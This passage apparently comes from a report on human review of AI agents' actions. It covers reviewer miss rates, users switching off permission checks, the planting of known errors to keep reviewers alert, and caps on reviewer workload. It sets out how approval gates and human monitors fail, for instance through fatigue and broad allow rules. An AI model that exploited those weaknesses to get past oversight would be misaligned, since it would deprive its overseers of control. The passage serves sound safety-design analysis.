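Weak reviewers make a limit on severe errors harder to justify. With perfect reviewers, moving 80 reviews from correctable actions to irreversible ones breaks even if a severe error causes a loss of 8,000 units. If reviewers catch only 13.6% of the irreversible errors but every correctable one, the break-even loss rises to about 59,000 units. If they are equally weak at both, it stays at 8,000. The low-prevalence effect, in which people miss rare targets more often, suggests a figure in between, because correctable errors are 400 times as common as irreversible ones.

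The biggest drawback of more checking may be that users switch the checks off. As of June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules are broad enough to allow almost anything. About 62% had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with checks off.

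In 80 of the 290 reports of file damage that Zhong and colleagues studied, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or delivery pressure, so a firm shouldn't treat them as evidence that its staff trust the agent.

If the checks were off for a quarter of the agent's irreversible actions, a classifier that catches 89% of the errors in the actions it checks would stop only 67% of all errors, and the yearly chance of a severe one would rise from 15% to 38%. A stricter gate that catches 95% would stop fewer errors than one that catches 89% if users bypassed the stricter gate for more than about 6% of actions and never bypassed the milder one. An administrator can prevent this by removing the option to switch checks off, but the firm then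 has to accept the delays.

### Planted errors and workload caps

Psychologists have tried many ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect, and most have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven changes Wolfe and colleagues tested in one series of experiments, only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports some success from misleading people about their performance, but a firm that did this to its reviewers would soon lose their trust.

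Planting known targets among the real ones is more practical. Airports already do this by adding images of fake weapons to scans of real luggage. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested the method in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. They had people search for rare letters and mixed in extra trials with known targets, giving feedback after each. In one experiment, the share of real targets that people found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms.

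The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When participants searched for two letters but every planted target was the same letter, they got no better at finding the other. So a firm that plants only payments to the wrong supplier may not make its reviewers any better at noticing a confidential attachment.

Evidence from medical screening is less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases didn't improve detection over having two people screen each image.

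To make one request in ten dangerous, the firm would have to plant about nine wrong actions a day among the 80 real ones. If reviewers then missed 16% of errors, as in Wolfe's experiment at that frequency, the yearly chance of a severe error would fall from 72% to 21%, still above a 10% limit. The 16% miss rate comes from picture searches, so it may not apply to reviewing agents' actions. The planted actions must also be harmless if someone approves them, as they were in Anthropic's experiment.

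Caps on reviewers' workloads have wide support, but there is little direct evidence that they work. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer. Firms would track how long reviewers spend on each request, how often they overrule the agent and how many planted errors they catch. When the load is too high, firms would slow the agents down, pause less important ones or add reviewers.

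The testers' results suggest that a cap alone would achieve little. If the firm split the 80 approvals between two people, neither would reach 50 in a day. But even at the testers' early-session rate of 17%, the yearly chance of a severe error would be 70%. A cap would help more if better prompts and clearer instructions first made fresh reviewers much more effective.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose giving reviewers who miss planted errors a break, a change of task or retraining. They also recommend regular rotation and practice at doing the work without AI. They don't test these measures. They warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may start working to improve their scores on planted errors. A reviewer whose pay depended only on catching planted errors could get a perfect score by refusing everything,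 so the firm should also count how many harmless actions each reviewer refuses.
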